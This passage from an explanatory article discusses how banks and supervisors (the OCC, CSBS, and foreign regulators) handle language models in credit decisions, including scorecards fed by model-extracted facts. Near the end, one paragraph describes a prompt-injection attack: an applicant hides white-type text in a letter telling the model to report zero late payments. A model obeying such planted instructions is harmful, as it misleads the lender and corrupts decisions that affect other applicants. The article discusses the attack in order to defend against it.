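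A bank with a waiver would need other safeguards, such as human oversight, better control of its data and frequent tests of whether the model gives the same answer to the same input. If a bank runs a language model on one loan file 200 times and gets "approve" 130 times, it learns that the outcome for that applicant depends largely on chance, without needing to explain the model's answers. But the test can't show whether the model decides for good reasons, since a model that consistently refused applicants for a bad reason would pass.

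Another safeguard is a circuit breaker, which automatically halts a model in extreme situations. A bank that normally refuses 20% of applicants could stop the model on any day when refusals exceed 30%. This would catch a sudden breakdown, but not a change that doesn't affect the total number of refusals, such as refusing 50 good borrowers and accepting 50 bad ones.

For models that determine a bank's capital, the paper suggests allowing complex ones only for certain kinds of loans, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement, which is based on its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are 100 million euros under the standard rules and 60 million under its own models. Under Basel III's floor of 72.5%, the bank has to use 72.5 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for models that nobody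 can explain, it would have to use 85 million.

The floor protects depositors from an overly optimistic model, even one that nobody understands, but it does not help a borrower whom the model wrongly refuses.

### "Super intelligence" in American banks

The US agencies excluded generative AI from their model risk guidance in April 2026. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complained that this left bankers to sort out many questions about generative AI themselves. The agencies had promised to ask banks for information about their use of AI. A report summarised in May by the law firm Orrick (2026) still described this request as planned, and it is unclear whether the agencies have published the request since.

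The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced a supervisory framework for its examiners on 4 November in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Under a recent executive order, "super intelligence" covers the technologies that the government used to call artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

In the framework, the OCC (2026) sets out 16 components, grouped under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars.

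| Pillar | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Risk classification |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, third-party risk, internal audit |

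None of the 16 components is devoted to explanation. Explanation is mainly considered in risk classification, for which the OCC describes four illustrative tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), one factor in determining the tier is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as refusal notices. This factor concerns why the model gave an output, and a bank could satisfy it without knowing what any weight does.

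The tier depends on what the bank does with the model. In the OCC's examples, real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. If a bank used one language model, with the same weights, to draft internal memos, to help an underwriter and to refuse applicants automatically, the examiner would expect different controls for each use. The OCC writes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

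This partly avoids the irony that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe. A use that nobody can explain may still be placed in a higher tier, but this usually leads to tighter limits, closer human oversight and more testing, all of which a bank can provide even for a model it cannot interpret.

Banks also have to keep testing a model after they start using it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that one round of validation may not be enough if the supplier updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the methods the OCC mentions include attacks by testers and using one language model to judge another. The second method also needs testing, since the results of Young's experiment with planted hints depended heavily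 on the judge.

The OCC also wants records that would let someone reconstruct a significant action by an AI system, according to the National Law Review. For a loan decision, a bank could keep the prompt, the applicant's documents, the model version and settings, and the answer. An auditor could then rerun the case with one fact changed, as long as that version of the model still exists. The record makes such tests possible, but on its own it doesn't show why the model refused the applicant.

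Human oversight requires a reviewer with the expertise, information, authority and time to reject what the model proposes, as the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* emphasises. An officer who has to approve 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is enough time to notice a missing document, but probably not to discover that the model misread a letter.

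The OCC's framework doesn't bind banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new standards or supervisory expectations, and banks must still meet their existing legal obligations, including giving accurate reasons to applicants they refuse.

### What state examiners want to know

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released its own framework for examining AI on 16 September 2026. The National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* describes its scoping questions, list of documents to request and procedures for reviewing governance, generative AI and inventories of AI uses. An optional worksheet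 helps examiners rate the risk of a single AI use.

Examiners mostly want to know where a firm uses AI, who is responsible for it and how the firm controls it. Even a bank that reports no AI could have to hand over its software and vendor inventories, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, because a supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or employees may be using unapproved tools. Supplements on model risk and consumer protection, written for lenders and other firms that aren't banks, may require more detail about individual decisions.

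Each state decides how far to use the framework. Alabama will use it in scheduled examinations from 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*. Some states have also issued their own guidance. Michigan expects financial firms to have a written AI programme and to make decisions that aren't inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). An examiner can test for inaccuracy and discrimination by comparing outcomes, but showing that a decision wasn't arbitrary is harder without giving a reason for it.

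### Different answers abroad

Supervisors in other countries also differ in how much they want to know about how a model works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared foreign guidelines on model risk dating from 2021 to 2023, and supervisors may have revised some of them since.

Canada's draft guideline of November 2023, among the most demanding, called for AI models to be explainable in how they reached an outcome and for validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand a model. A bank could hardly claim that a language model met these requirements based on good test results alone.

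The British principles of May 2023 place more emphasis on a model's limits. Banks have to understand the merits and limitations of their models and communicate them to users. For example, a bank could tell its loan officers that a language model often misreads handwritten payslips, even if the bank doesn't know which weights cause the errors.

Under Singapore's principles for the use of AI in finance, firms should give customers a way to inquire about individual decisions, appeal against them and ask for a review. But in 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore observed a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI or assessing its fairness. Testing can be difficult too, because some tasks, unlike predicting whether a loan will default, have no agreed right answer. Two good summaries of the same file, for example, can differ in almost every sentence.

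The Swiss supervisor FINMA examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to customers, investors or auditors. It wanted to understand what drives a model's results, or how the model behaves under different conditions. Since a firm can establish how a model behaves by testing it, a model with unreadable weights could still satisfy FINMA.

### Keeping the model away from the decision

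The simplest solution is to keep language models out of final credit and pricing decisions. The 2024 reviews cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that financial firms used AI mostly to make internal work more productive and were cautious about using it for critical decisions. They used language models to search for and summarise information and to write reports for clients and managers. By November 2026, the OCC listed credit decisions among the normal activities in which examiners may come across AI, though this doesn't show how many banks let a language model make them.

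Banning language models from making final decisions may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a loan officer decides every case but reads only the model's one-page summary of a 50-page file. If the summary mentions two late payments but leaves out that the bank's own computer failure caused them, the officer may refuse the loan and honestly give the late payments as the reason. But the model's selection of facts also influenced the decision, and the officer can't explain that selection.

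### A scorecard fed by a language model

A bank can restrict the model further by having it extract a few named facts from each applicant's documents, and leaving the weighing of those facts to a scorecard. The earlier three-input model can serve as an example:

ln(odds of repayment) = 3.7 − 0.02 × utilisation − 0.6 × late payments + 0.05 × account age

The bank takes utilisation and account age from its own records. For late payments, it asks a language model to read the applicant's letters and return a whole number.

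One applicant has used 40% of her card limit and held her account for eight years. She writes: "My landlord reported my rent late twice last year, but withdrew one report when he found my transfer." The correct number of late-rent reports still standing is 1, but suppose the model returns 2.

| | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 2 |
| Log-odds of repayment | 2.7 | 2.1 |
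| Score | 580 | 562 |
| Decision, with a pass mark of 575 | Approved | Refused |

The coefficient accounts for the whole difference between the two scores, because −0.6 in log-odds is worth −17.3 points. The refusal notice would list late payments, which accurately describes what the scorecard did. But the scorecard doesn't show why the language model counted two late payments. That count came from the same unreadable weights as the model's other answers.

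The bank has still gained something, because anyone who reads the letter can see that the number should be 1, whereas nobody can tell that a language model's "decline" is wrong just by looking at it. The bank can also have the model quote the sentence it based the number on. A reviewer only has to decide whether that sentence supports the number, so it doesn't matter much whether it really caused the answer. Omissions are harder to spot, because if the model misses a late payment altogether, there is no sentence to check and the reviewer would have to read the whole file.

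The bank can also measure the error rate. If staff read 500 letters themselves and find 15 wrong numbers, the rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 5%. Most of these errors won't change a decision, because most applicants aren't within 17 points of the pass mark.

All this depends on the language model extracting facts. If the bank instead asked it to rate "attitude to debt" from 0 to 10, the scorecard would still have a readable coefficient for the rating, but two employees might read the same letter and disagree about the right number. Almost anything in the letter could then affect the model's rating, as with the concept scores described earlier.

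Reading errors also change the coefficient itself if the bank fits the scorecard to extracted data. In a linear regression with one input, errors that are unrelated to the true values shrink the coefficient by the factor

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

If the true number of late payments has a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.25, the factor is 0.8. Logistic regression behaves roughly the same way, so the coefficient would be about −0.48 instead of −0.6, and a late payment would lower the score by about 14 points instead of 17. The coefficient still describes the formula exactly, but it now applies to the language model's count of late payments rather than the true number.

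The model may make more errors for some applicants than for others. Suppose it misreads 2% of letters in fluent English and 8% of the rest. The scorecard has no input for language, so a reviewer who checked every coefficient would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the bank would have to compare error rates between groups of letters.

An update to the language model can shift scores too. If a new version starts counting payments that were one day late, the average number of late payments per applicant might rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The average score would then fall by about 5 points, even though the applicants and coefficients hadn't changed. The bank can catch this by tracking the average of each extracted number and having the model reread a fixed set of letters after every update.

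An applicant could also add a line in white type to a letter, telling the model to report no late payments. This attack is known as prompt injection. A scorecard filled in by hand doesn't have this weakness, because its inputs are numbers, which can't contain instructions. When a model fills in the scorecard, the scorecard still limits the damage. If the model can return only the number of late payments, the most an attacker can get is a zero, whereas a model that made the whole decision might approve the loan.

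With this design, factors that have no variable in the scorecard don't affect the score. If an applicant paid late because she was in hospital, a loan officer might disregard the late payment, and so might a language model that made the whole decision. The bank could add "late because of illness" as an input, but it would need enough past cases to estimate the coefficient.

### When the supplier keeps the weights

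Few banks can afford to train a large language model, so most depend on a supplier. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that suppliers may refuse, for commercial reasons, to explain how a model works or how they trained it, which makes independent validation difficult.

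A bank that uses a model only through an online service can't split the model's weights into pieces or calculate gradients. It can still remove a passage from a letter and see how the output changes, though this takes many runs if the service returns text without probabilities.

Supervisors disagree about how a bank should treat a supplier's model that it doesn't fully understand. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates says that the bank must not consider such a model fit for purpose. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that the bank may have to validate it with the best information available. Read strictly, the Emirati rule would exclude every large language model, including those whose weights anyone can download, since nobody fully understands them.

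The OCC instead emphasises responsibility and contracts. According to Greenberg Traurig, a bank generally remains accountable for the risks when an outside company develops or hosts the model. This includes models built into another supplier's product. For example, a loan-processing program may send every letter to a language model run by a company the bank has no contract with. According to the National Law Review, the OCC suggests that banks consider whether their contracts require advance notice of important changes, and whether they have enough rights to test, restrict or stop using the system.

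In the EU, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models includes a form for documenting their models. A bank can use such a form to learn what the developer intended the model for and broadly how it was trained, but not to explain a refusal.

A bank can avoid some of these problems by running a downloadable model on its own computers. It could then use the methods that need the model's weights, though none yet produces reasons good enough for a refusal notice. The more practical benefit is that the model stays the same until the bank changes it. An auditor can rerun last year's application on last year's model, which may be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn that version.

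### Can tests replace an explanation?

Supporters of testing can point out that reading a model's coefficients may not reveal its errors, such as a coefficient that has the right sign but is too small. Comparing predictions with outcomes could reveal such an error, unless something has distorted the outcomes, as treatment did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Explanations can also lead reviewers to reject good results. EU rules require the estimates behind a bank's capital to be plausible and intuitive, but two Dutch supervisors, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, note that AI's unintuitive estimates sometimes turn out to be better than a traditional model's.

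Refusing every model that nobody can explain also has a downside. If a language model finds reliable borrowers whom a scorecard misses, a ban would deny those people loans. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a similar argument about risk management and service to customers.

The main objection is that tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose a bank tries a model on 3,000 letters and finds no serious error. The 95% upper limit for the error rate is then about 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%, so a bank that processes 100,000 letters a year could still make 100 serious errors. This limit holds only if future letters resemble the test letters, which they may not if applicants hide instructions in white type. With a scorecard, a reviewer can work out the highest and lowest possible scores from the table without running tests.

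A bank may also need two years to find out whether its borrowers repay. By then the supplier may have replaced the model several times, so the bank would have good evidence about a version it no longer uses. The bank can test sooner whether the model extracts facts correctly, which is another advantage of weighing those facts with a scorecard that changes less often.

Refusals are the hardest decisions to test, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them, but few banks would want to lose money that way, and only the people in the sample would benefit. A specific reason lets each refused applicant look for a mistake. The woman whose landlord withdrew his report would see "late payments" on her notice, and she could send the bank the landlord's correction.
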